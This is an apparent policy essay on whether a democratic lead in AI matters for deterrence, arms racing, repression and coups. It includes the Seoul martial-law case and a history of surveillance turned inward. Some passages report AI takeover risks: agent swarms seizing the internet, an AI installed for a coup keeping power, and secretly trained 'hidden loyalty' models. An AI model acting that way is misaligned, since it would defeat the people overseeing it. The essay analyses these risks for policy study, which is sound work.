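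The United States had the best AI and Iran had no frontier developer, but Iran still fought when the two went to war. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that one witness told Congress Iran had attacked American troops with weapons that ran on Chinese AI. If this single claim is true, a country with almost no AI industry could buy or borrow enough AI to fight with. The war is weak evidence about deterrence, though, because the United States and Israel were the attackers.

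The Chinese military is also buying AI. According to Anthropic, it has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. The report, carried in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), concludes that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. So China seems to have models good enough for much military work but, like the Pentagon, seems to be having trouble putting them to use.

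A lead of a few months is probably worth most in cyber operations. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos in April, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who gets an equally good model half a year later will find those bugs fixed on updated computers. But a country that is behind can still attack. Democracy Now! cites a Financial Times account of an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan's government, suspected to have come from China, in which the AI kept re-ranking its plans as new evidence came in.

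In other kinds of warfare, a lead of a few months probably counts for less. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI improves armed forces gradually, rivals can keep rough parity by developing their own. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. Bauschard similarly argues that the practical test is whether one side can do something that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from, and that a general can learn little about that from a better benchmark score.

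Parrack's argument relies less on the quality of models. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, which he writes would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. This seems a sounder basis for military strength than a lead on benchmarks, because computing power is harder to copy than a model. But the argument assumes that companies would turn their computers over to defence when it mattered, and that the armed forces would know what to do with so many AI workers.

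### Whether rivals hold back or strike first

The nearest precedent for a very large lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. It did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, although he did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city. It also gave him a strong reason to hurry his own bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The monopoly seems to have limited how far he went, but it sped up the arms race and lasted only four years, so both supporters and critics of a democratic lead in AI can cite it.

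The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, is one of the best-known critics of Amodei's entente. He argues that the strategy is against America's own interests, whatever one thinks of American values. He believes companies are closer to building AI smarter than people than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first also loses. He calls this a suicide race because, unlike an arms race, no country can win it. He wants the United States and China each to restrict such systems at home out of self-interest and compete over AI tools that people can control.

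Tegmark's argument depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Amodei takes that danger seriously, and wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the whole internet. But in November he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Tegmark and Amodei disagree about whether developers can solve the problem in time, and neither can yet prove his view.

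Katzke and Futerman try to avoid that dispute by accepting the assumptions of people who want to race and arguing that racing is still self-defeating. They assume that the first state with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, could defeat any other army, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, China and Russia would have to treat an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence.

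This matters because nuclear powers keep the peace between themselves by being able to strike back after an attack. If superintelligence could take that ability away, a rival might prefer a limited attack now to helplessness later. It could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and it would have to act before the system was finished. In their analysis a country can race without a serious risk of such an attack only if one of these conditions holds:

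- Its rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do.
- It can keep the project secret.
- Its rivals think that they can win the race themselves.

None of these would reassure a supporter of racing. If rivals are unaware of the danger, the assumption that governments are well informed is wrong. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. If a rival expects to win, the race is close and victory is far from certain. Katzke and Futerman add that Amodei's public hope for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

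They also warn that the winner of a race might lose control of the AI it built, or might end up with so much power in a few hands that its own democracy would not survive. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for precautions. They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and each races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

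A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. It does better by holding back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so trustworthy inspections could keep both countries from racing. If it valued racing alone at 5, it would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and inspections would not change its decision.

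The conclusion depends on how much a country thinks it would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman rank winning below mutual restraint because of the dangers they list. Someone who thinks a careful democracy can keep control of superintelligence will rank it higher, and for that person the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. They acknowledge that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and most of what the Pentagon is buying now fits that description.

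*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a policy of deterrence based on the threat of attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the national commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data and works for the Pentagon. They expect a state that saw a rival seeking sole control of superintelligence to sabotage the attempt. It might start with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to ruin a training run. If those failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling systems, or bomb the data centres. Because every government knows its rivals could do this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

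They think the world is already roughly in this position, and that governments could make it more stable by spelling out which actions would bring which responses and by building data centres far from cities. They oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because it would invite sabotage, but they want the United States to compete in other ways, for example by making more of its own chips and drones.

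Sabotage, however, is harder to organise than nuclear retaliation. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a bid for superintelligence would be a matter of degree and would run on computers that also do ordinary work. An attacker would have to know when to act, and might only cause a delay. If AI improved itself within weeks, the attack might come too late. If the threat of sabotage did work, it would also prevent a democratic lead from becoming as large as Amodei wants.

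Nobody knows how China would respond to an overwhelming lead, but its responses to the present one are public. When Amodei published his plan to slow down AI, which also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times quoted researchers who complained that he wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, said that an AI company stops being an ordinary company and becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. That status could also make the company a military target in a war.

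So far, though, China has mostly behaved like a competitor trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner alleges that it also stirs up American opposition to data centres, which would be a mild form of sabotage. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to general AI. Beijing could see a lead that Washington considers a safety margin as a reason to act before it is too late. A lead of about eight months does not seem to have had that effect, but nobody knows what a lead of two years would do.

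### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei answers the critics by proposing to slow down by no more than the size of the lead. As Bauschard describes the September plan, companies in democracies could use their lead over Chinese projects to make their AI safer, but could not slow down beyond that.

Nobody knows precisely how large the lead is. Since 2023 it has varied between four and 14 months, so a country that slowed down for eight months could keep some of its lead or lose all of it. A country that uses its whole lead on safety also has none left to deter rivals. Leavy (2026) sums up the hawkish objection in his title, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

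Parrack defends slowing down on different grounds. He thinks the lead that matters is in computing power, which a slowdown in research would not use up. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore match Chinese progress with only part of its computers and use the rest for safety and security. He also doubts that racing saves much time, since OpenAI has lost weeks to months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents misbehaved. He would use some of the extra time from a slowdown to make the companies' systems harder to break into, because a lead is worth little if spies can steal the models overnight.

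This is a better argument than Amodei's, but selling China millions of H200s would give away the advantage on which it rests.

It also matters whether China would slow down too. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that it would not "complete BS". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took the opposite view of what makes China willing to negotiate. According to Axios, he said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. By November the two governments had moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei praises.

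Bessent may be right, but the hotline does not prove it. China agreed to talk when it was several months behind, but also after a summer of alarming incidents with AI agents, so fear of the technology would explain the talks just as well as fear of the Americans does. In September, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged both governments to begin with their shared fear of losing control of AI.

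### What an autocratic lead would do to freedom

Chinese purchasing records offer some evidence of what AI does for an autocracy. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest nearby.

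Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because places that buy surveillance technology may differ from others in many ways. The economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually brought people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had not. The firms also produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract, for private customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, which made repression more effective.

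The design is clever, but it measures visible unrest, not how free people feel. Censorship may have hidden some protests, perhaps more of them in the most closely watched places. The technology is also older than today's language models, which can read messages as well as recognise faces.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a companion study by the same four economists, examined 1,636 AI export deals with 136 countries. Chinese firms made 201 deals for facial recognition, compared with 128 for American firms. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. The study found no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases also tended to coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, though this does not show that the technology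 caused the decline.

These results support Anthropic's claim that Chinese surveillance exports help other autocrats. They give less support to the idea that a democratic lead would prevent this. China did all of it while American companies led in chips, and it did not need a frontier model. Repression requires AI that is good enough and cheap enough. The Center for a New American Security found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so no government can recall them. The best ones passed GPT-4o long ago, and GPT-4o could already guess Reddit users' politics. A lead of eight months, or even two years, will not protect a dissident in an autocracy that can already run such a model.

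The source of the technology may still matter. If American firms do not sell disproportionately to governments facing unrest, a world that buys mostly American AI might be a little freer than one that buys mostly Chinese AI. Which country's AI the world buys would depend more on price and export rules than on which country has the best model. A lead could still protect people in democracies by deterring attack or coercion from abroad.

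### What would settle the question

The claims about military strength would be the easiest to check. Armed forces could publish how often their AI is right on each task, including in bad conditions, or let independent testers do so. They could also run exercises in which some units have the newest models and others have models eight months older. If the units performed about equally well, an American lead of that size would give little advantage on the battlefield.

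Deterrence is harder to test, because when an attack doesn't happen there is no record of why. But the size of the lead has changed at known dates. The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022 and loosened the rules in December 2025, Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, and Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes counts of the Chinese military aircraft that approach the island. If a lead deters, those counts should fall after the gap widens and rise after it narrows. If a lead instead makes rivals think they must act before it is too late, the reverse should happen. Elections in Taiwan and American arms sales also affect the counts, and a handful of dates would not prove much, but a clear pattern in either direction would be better evidence than anyone has now.

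To study repression, economists could repeat the weather study with purchases of language models instead of cameras. If the newest models suppressed unrest much better than older ones, the case for keeping them from autocracies would be considerably stronger.

The dispute over racing could depend on whether inspectors can detect cheating. The United States and China could run a trial in which each tries to hide a large training run from the other's inspectors. Mutual restraint would be a realistic alternative to a race if the inspectors usually found the run. If they usually missed it, Amodei would have a much better reason to insist on staying ahead.

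## Whether forces that need fewer people are easier to misuse

To stay ahead in security AI, a government has to give machines work that soldiers, police and analysts do now. Any of those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a reporter. Amodei fears losing this check when drones replace soldiers, and civil-liberties groups fear the same when models replace analysts. It is uncertain how much protection people in these jobs provide.

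*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. If a government badly harms the part of the population its forces come from, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. A unit or a single officer can also refuse a particular order.

### The arithmetic of refusal

If an unlawful operation needs *n* people, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.98ⁿ.

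| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

If each person in an operation independently has a 98 percent chance of obeying, a leader who cuts the operation from 100 people to five raises the chance that everyone obeys from 13 to 90 percent.

This assumes that one refusal stops the operation, but a commander can usually replace someone who refuses. If it takes ten refusals out of 100, refusals will stop the operation only about once in 30,000 attempts. A few scattered refusers won't stop it unless one of them holds a post that no one else can fill in time.

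The calculation also assumes that soldiers decide independently, but they watch one another, and mass refusal happens because they follow each other. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that most officers try to join the side they expect to win because they don't want to fight their own comrades. If everyone obeyed on 24 nights out of 25 and half refused on the other night, the average refusal rate would still be 2 percent, but ten or more people would refuse on one night in 25 rather than one in 30,000.

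Copies of one AI model are even less independent. Whether a force has five drones or five million, if they all run the same model, they will all obey a certain kind of order or all refuse it. Copies can respond a little differently to the same words, but a commander can repeat the order. A model that refuses at random 2 percent of the time will refuse both times in only 1 of 2,500 cases.

The odds for machines may therefore not be very different from those for soldiers who follow each other. The bigger difference is that a leader can find out beforehand what a machine will do. A president who wants to know whether his officers would help him seize power has to sound some of them out, and any of them could report him. With a model, his staff could give a copy the order a thousand times on an isolated computer. If it refused, they could retrain it and try again, and only a handful of people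 would know.

### Sudden seizure and slow loss

The sudden danger is the subject of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. They argue that seizing power has always required many helpers, and that AI could remove this requirement in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government could fill the armed forces and agencies with AI that obeys him rather than the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and other organisations would then install it without knowing.
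- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion that no one else could match.

AI that is openly loyal to a leader is most relevant to a self-coup, since the leader already has the authority to decide what the forces buy. The possibility of hidden loyalty gives some support to the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might secretly alter a model, but a company that publishes its red lines is less likely to do this than one that publishes none.

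A commenter on LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that someone planning a coup would have to trust the AI to take power for him and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. The AI might then keep the power for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate risks, but on this argument an attempt by people makes takeover by AI more likely. Fear of this might deter a careful leader, though relying on that would be unwise because people who attempt coups have already accepted a large risk of prison or death.

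Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens could lose power more slowly, without anyone planning it. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given citizens leverage. If AI does most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits. If AI does most of the policing, the state needs less voluntary cooperation and can predict unrest and stop it early, so protests become less effective. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

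Their closest real example is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments tend to answer less to their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Oil states show what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers, but they still employ many soldiers and police, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a government stops needing enforcers.

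Rules about who may control automated forces, and about access to the best models, could prevent a sudden seizure of power. They would do little about the slower danger, because every step might be lawful and popular. Even honest governments would want an AI administration, because it takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and works all night. Competition with other states adds to the pressure to adopt one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

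### What history says about defections and mass armies

Research on protest gives some support to the sudden version of the argument. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Defections by soldiers and police made nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed. One of Chenoweth and Stephan's explanations is that troops are more reluctant to shoot at unarmed people, some of whom they may know.

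Defections could also be partly a result of an uprising's success. If soldiers want to be on the winning side, as Singh argues, many will defect because the government is already losing. But an AI-controlled drone has no relatives in the crowd and doesn't fear trial after the government falls, so replacing soldiers with such drones would remove both reasons to defect.

The slow version relies more on the history of mass armies. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive because they depended on their people. A state that wanted motivated soldiers from the whole population had a reason to extend political rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting 18-year-olds for Vietnam.

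But mass armies have often existed in countries without political rights. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history, and North Korea has a huge one today. Military service seems to help people win the vote mainly where they can already organise and make demands.

There is also little sign that people lose rights when the state stops needing them as soldiers. Americans kept the vote after the United States ended conscription in 1973 and moved to a volunteer military. This counts against a quick or automatic loss of leverage over the state, but it is weaker evidence about automation, because a volunteer army is still made up of people who can refuse orders.

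### Seoul, 3 December 2024

The best recent test of whether enforcers matter is the attempted self-coup by Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. He declared martial law, which the country had not been under since 1981, and sent soldiers and police to the Assembly.

He had to act fast, because the Assembly can vote to end martial law. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, allegedly told the head of the special forces to keep the number of lawmakers inside below 150, half the Assembly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Arrest and Indict Kim Yong-hyun for Leading Rebellion*.

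| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 p.m. | An officer refuses the special forces' first request to fly helicopters across Seoul |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
| About 1:00 a.m. | A colonel tells his troops to wait at a bridge on the way to the Assembly |
| 1:02 a.m. | Lawmakers vote to end martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Martial law ends |

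The force was large for the job. Prosecutors counted more than 4,700 soldiers and police sent to the Assembly and the election commission. Lim reports in *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* that the soldiers brought about 10,000 live rounds, but that the military says it kept the rounds in vehicles and helicopters and did not hand them out.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how officers at many levels obstructed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over the capital, refused the helicopters three times because their crews would not clearly state the purpose of the flights. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a phone call from Yoon, who wanted his help arresting politicians. The chief lawyer of one army corps advised that joining the operation would be illegal, and the corps stayed out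 while others sent troops.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun had sent the special forces to the Assembly. According to Taipei Times (2025), he testified that Yoon then called and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not pass on the order because, he said, he had judged it "clearly illegal" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024)).

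Other soldiers only stalled. Yoon suspected election fraud and had ordered troops to inspect the election commission's computers. All seven lawyers of the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to seizing the commission's servers. Soldiers who arrived there killed time by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, a lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024), and they took no servers.

Four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The judges said the Assembly could vote promptly only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively, according to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the verdict. A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, and both sides appealed.

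### Which steps automated forces would have changed

Wang (2025), in the Korea Herald column *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, thinks the plan would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had come 40 minutes earlier, the soldiers had crossed the bridge, and the special forces had quickly dragged out the lawmakers. Automation would have affected some of these steps more than others.

The helicopter delay is the clearest case. Asia Business Daily puts it at 42 minutes, and without it the special forces would have arrived at about 10:58 p.m., two hours before the vote. An automated airspace system might have cleared the helicopters within seconds on the defence minister's authority. A system that required a stated purpose could have done better, but the crews could have entered a false one. Colonel Kim noticed that the answers he was getting made no sense, and he was senior enough to act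 on that.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's decision to halt his troops at Seogang Bridge probably mattered less than Wang thinks. The government gave him a medal for it, but Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that special prosecutors later indicted him and deny that he refused his orders. Herald Business reports evidence that he first told his men to take batons and remove people from the Assembly, and changed the order only at around 1 a.m. If so, the halt came minutes before the vote. Changing the order could still have spared people who were in the way, because an automated unit might have gone in on the first order.

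Drones would have been little use for dragging out the lawmakers, since they can threaten and kill but cannot carry a person out of a building. Prosecutors allege that Yoon told the head of the capital's defence command that his troops could shoot if necessary to get in. Yoon's lawyer dismissed the prosecutors' account as one-sided (ABS-CBN, *S. Korean prosecutors say Yoon authorized 'shooting' during martial law bid*, 2024). Armed drones are much more useful to a leader who is willing to kill legislators than to one who only wants them out of the room. Robots that can handle people gently but firmly would also help the second kind of leader.

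The defence minister wanted the locations of 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders. The intelligence service's deputy head and the national police chief both failed to help. One willing analyst could have found most of the 14 using an AI model with access to phone records or purchased location data, though someone would still have had to make the arrests.

**The election commission.** An AI agent that broke into the commission's network could have copied its data without soldiers, lawyers or noodles.

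**The vote itself.** Wang leaves out the vote, which may be the most important factor. The troops withdrew after it because officers treated it as binding. The defence minister was slower to accept it. Prosecutors say he kept phoning a commander after 1:03 a.m. to ask why the troops could not enter the chamber. Machines under the minister's direct control would have stayed until he recalled them, unless someone had built them to withdraw after a vote of the Assembly.

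One part of the plan that did use unmanned aircraft went ahead. Before declaring martial law, Yoon approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke an attack that would give him a pretext. An appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for this on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). The drones may not have been decisive, since soldiers who do not know a mission's purpose have no reason to refuse it, whatever they are flying. But a mission that needs few people is easier to keep secret.

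So automation would probably have given Yoon more time and better information. It would not have been enough on its own, at least with the technology of 2024, because citizens surrounded the building, lawmakers climbed its walls, and Yoon's plan was poor. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the trial court counted the plan's lack of sophistication in his favour at sentencing. AI could also supply better planning.

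### People also obey

Some officers refused Yoon's orders, but others carried out at least some of them. Although the police chief did not arrest lawmakers, he had his men shut the gates, and Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court found he knew Yoon's orders were unlawful. He was sentenced to 12 years in prison, as was Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded the special mission group, for his part in the operation (Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026)). Soldiers at the election commission confiscated staff's phones and recorded its computer systems. According to Wang, the generals mostly tried to do what Yoon wanted, and the resistance came from officers below them. He suggests this was partly because the defence minister had promoted generals who, like the minister, came from the military academy.

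In May 1980 South Korean troops violently put down a popular uprising on behalf of the general Chun Doo-hwan. Prosecutors invoked that crackdown when they asked for the death penalty for former president Yoon Suk Yeol (JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek death sentence for former president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2026)). The earlier presidents Rhee Syngman and Park Chung-hee had also abused martial law, and Won (2025) writes in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that the public then "could do little but endure". Rhee, Park and Chun all depended on human soldiers, who obeyed them.

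The historian Christopher Browning describes a worse example in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, a German police battalion received orders to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of roughly 500 men accepted at once, close to the 2 percent in the calculation above. More men avoided the shooting later that day, but the battalion still murdered some 1,500 people.

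Human discretion can also work against democracy. Chun first gained power through an army mutiny in 1979, and he might have found it harder to use an automated force that obeyed only the civilian government. In a country whose generals are more dangerous than its president, such a force could make democracy safer. In the United States, where the elected president commands the armed forces and a military coup seems unlikely, a self-coup is the more plausible danger, and automation makes one easier.

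The protection that people provide against misuse therefore varies a great deal. South Korea's officers behaved differently in 2024, after nearly four decades of democracy, with the memory of 1980 and a real prospect of trials. Amodei and the civil-liberties groups are right that an automated force would remove this protection. But a free country's institutions produce the protection as much as they result from it, so automation would remove less of it where those institutions are weak.

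### Machines that refuse, or remember

A more hopeful answer is that developers could build AI that refuses criminal orders more reliably than frightened 20-year-old soldiers do, because neither fear of a court martial nor hope of promotion would sway it. In Seoul, it could have compared Yoon's decree with the constitution in seconds. The decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, although the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law, so the conflict was easy to see.

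Other cases would be less clear, and a model has only the information its operators let it have. Soldiers at the Assembly could see that they faced unarmed citizens, but operators could tell a model that the same people were North Korean agents, which is more or less what Yoon said of his opponents. If the government that might give the unlawful order also decides how the model responds, it can remove the model's refusals beforehand. The Pentagon has already asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses.

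South Korea is instead trying to strengthen soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Its defence ministry has proposed giving them a legal basis for challenging orders that may be unlawful, and is considering listing the kinds they may refuse, such as those given under an illegal declaration of martial law (Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Such a list would also help developers train AI to refuse orders, because training a model on a phrase as vague as "unlawful orders" would not produce predictable results.

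Automated forces could also record every order. In the Korean trials, witnesses have contradicted each other about who ordered what, and the former head of the capital's defence command denied receiving an order that his subordinates described. A complete log would have settled this. It might also make a commander hesitate before passing on a criminal order. But a leader who expects to win will not worry much about evidence, since he would control the courts and the log afterwards. Records help most when someone outside his control holds copies.

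### What would settle the question

Researchers could test some of this now by replaying the night of 3 December as an exercise, with serving officers in one group and AI models in the commanders' posts in another. They could record how many refuse orders, at what point, and how often a reworded order or a false report changes the decision. They would need to run many copies of each model to see how similarly the copies behave. If models refused more consistently than officers, and still refused after a determined team had tried to retrain them, there would be much less reason to fear automated forces.

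Armed forces could also publish, for each automated system, the smallest number of people who must cooperate to carry out an order once it is known. This would usually exclude the mechanics and technicians who maintain drones and data centres. They could refuse too, but they usually do their work before anyone knows what the order will be. A drone swarm that needs 80 people after that point is not very different from an infantry company, but a swarm that needs only five is.

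Many rulers have kept a well-paid guard separate from the regular army, the closest historical parallel to a force that needs few people. Political scientists could learn more about small forces by comparing how often self-coups succeeded when leaders relied on such guards and when they had to use ordinary troops and police. The comparison would be imperfect because leaders who manage to build a guard may already be stronger than others.

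A good place to start studying the slow form would be the Chinese facial-recognition contracts collected for *AI-tocracy*. Employment records from the same cities could show whether local governments that bought the cameras went on to hire fewer police. If police numbers fell while control became tighter, AI would be replacing the people who might refuse orders. If police numbers stayed level or rose, AI would so far only be extending officers' reach, and the government would still depend on their obedience.

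## Whether tools bought for foreign threats come to be used at home

An automated force used only against foreign armies would threaten few citizens, even if it took very few people to run. Amodei's comparison of armed democracies to an immune system assumes that their weapons and surveillance tools are mostly used against foreign threats. There is half a century of evidence on this from the United States and a few years' worth from Europe. Most of it comes from scandals, so it is good evidence that these tools come to be used at home but poor evidence of how often.

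### Why methods might come home

In *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Lasswell (1941) asked what would happen to societies that lived for years under the threat of air attack. He thought soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", might become the most powerful group. Governments would judge every social change by what it added to fighting strength. Plebiscites would replace elections, though rulers would still speak in the name of democracy. Rulers would also need to be persuasive, because a discontented worker can easily sabotage a modern factory. Lasswell stressed that this outcome was probable but "not inevitable", and he asked readers to judge its likelihood for themselves.

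His article describes where a threatened society might end up, but gives little detail on how a particular tool comes to be used at home. The economists Coyne and Hall (2014) offer an explanation in *Perfecting Tyranny*. A government faces few legal limits when it acts abroad, so it can try out new methods of control on foreigners. Some of those methods then return home, which they call the *boomerang effect*. In their book *Tyranny Comes Home*, they trace it through people, organisations and equipment. Soldiers and spies bring home skills that are most valuable in similar work. Agencies that grew during a war look for new tasks when it ends. Equipment built for the war becomes cheap enough for the police to buy. A review on LSE Blogs adds a condition from the book, that fear of an outside enemy makes citizens less likely to question any of this.

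One American example is Ralph Van Deman, an army officer who organised intelligence files on Filipinos during the US occupation of the Philippines. He went on to build the Army's intelligence branch in the First World War, when it also spied on Americans. British interrogators hooded prisoners, deprived them of sleep and subjected them to loud noise in colonial conflicts, including those in Kenya and Aden. In 1971 they used the same methods within the United Kingdom, on 14 men in Northern Ireland. The British government banned the methods less than a year later, in March 1972.

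These examples show that the mechanism exists, but Coyne and Hall picked cases in which a tool or practice used abroad came to be used at home. Many others have not. For example, American forces have killed people abroad with armed drones for more than 20 years, but police in the United States have not adopted the practice. The nearest case was in 2016, when Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman.

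### What the Church Committee found

The fullest record of any democracy's agencies turning inward comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the US intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its final report covers several programmes that began with a foreign purpose:

- **Telegrams.** The National Security Agency and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams from three American companies between 1945 and 1975. At first they wanted foreign governments' messages. Later, analysts also picked out messages by or about Americans on a watch list, including opponents of the Vietnam War.
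- **Letters.** Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, mostly to and from the Soviet Union. It built an index of almost 1.5 million names from them.
- **Protesters.** From 1967 the CIA looked for foreign control of the anti-war movement, in an operation it called CHAOS. It told the White House repeatedly that it had found very little, and carried on. By the end it had indexed some 300,000 names and opened files on about 7,200 Americans.

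The Army compiled files on at least 100,000 Americans in the same years. The FBI, which had always worked domestically, borrowed methods from counter-espionage to disrupt groups such as the Communist Party and civil rights organisations. William Sullivan, who had run much of this work, told the committee that techniques used against Soviet agents were "brought home against any organization against which we were targeted".

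Church warned in a television interview in August 1975 that the National Security Agency's abilities "could be turned around on the American people". The agency had already used them on Americans by then, though on a smaller scale than he feared.

The exposure led to new limits. The attorney general issued guidelines in 1976, and the FBI's open domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to about 600 by late 1976. Congress passed a law on intelligence wiretaps in 1978. These limits did not always work. In the 1980s the FBI used its powers against foreign terrorism to investigate CISPES, an American group that opposed US policy in El Salvador, and closed the case in 1985 without charges. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps of Americans' international calls without the court orders that the 1978 law required, and the public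 learned of it only in December 2005.

The limits held reasonably well for about 23 years and then gave way in a crisis. Defenders of the agencies can fairly say that a democracy found the abuses and stopped them, though the telegram programme ran for 30 years before anyone outside ended it.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The best numbers on domestic use of a foreign surveillance tool concern Section 702. FBI staff may search the messages collected under it for an American's name, phone number or email address. Critics call these *backdoor searches*, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes a count of them for each year from December to November.

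| Year | Search terms for Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
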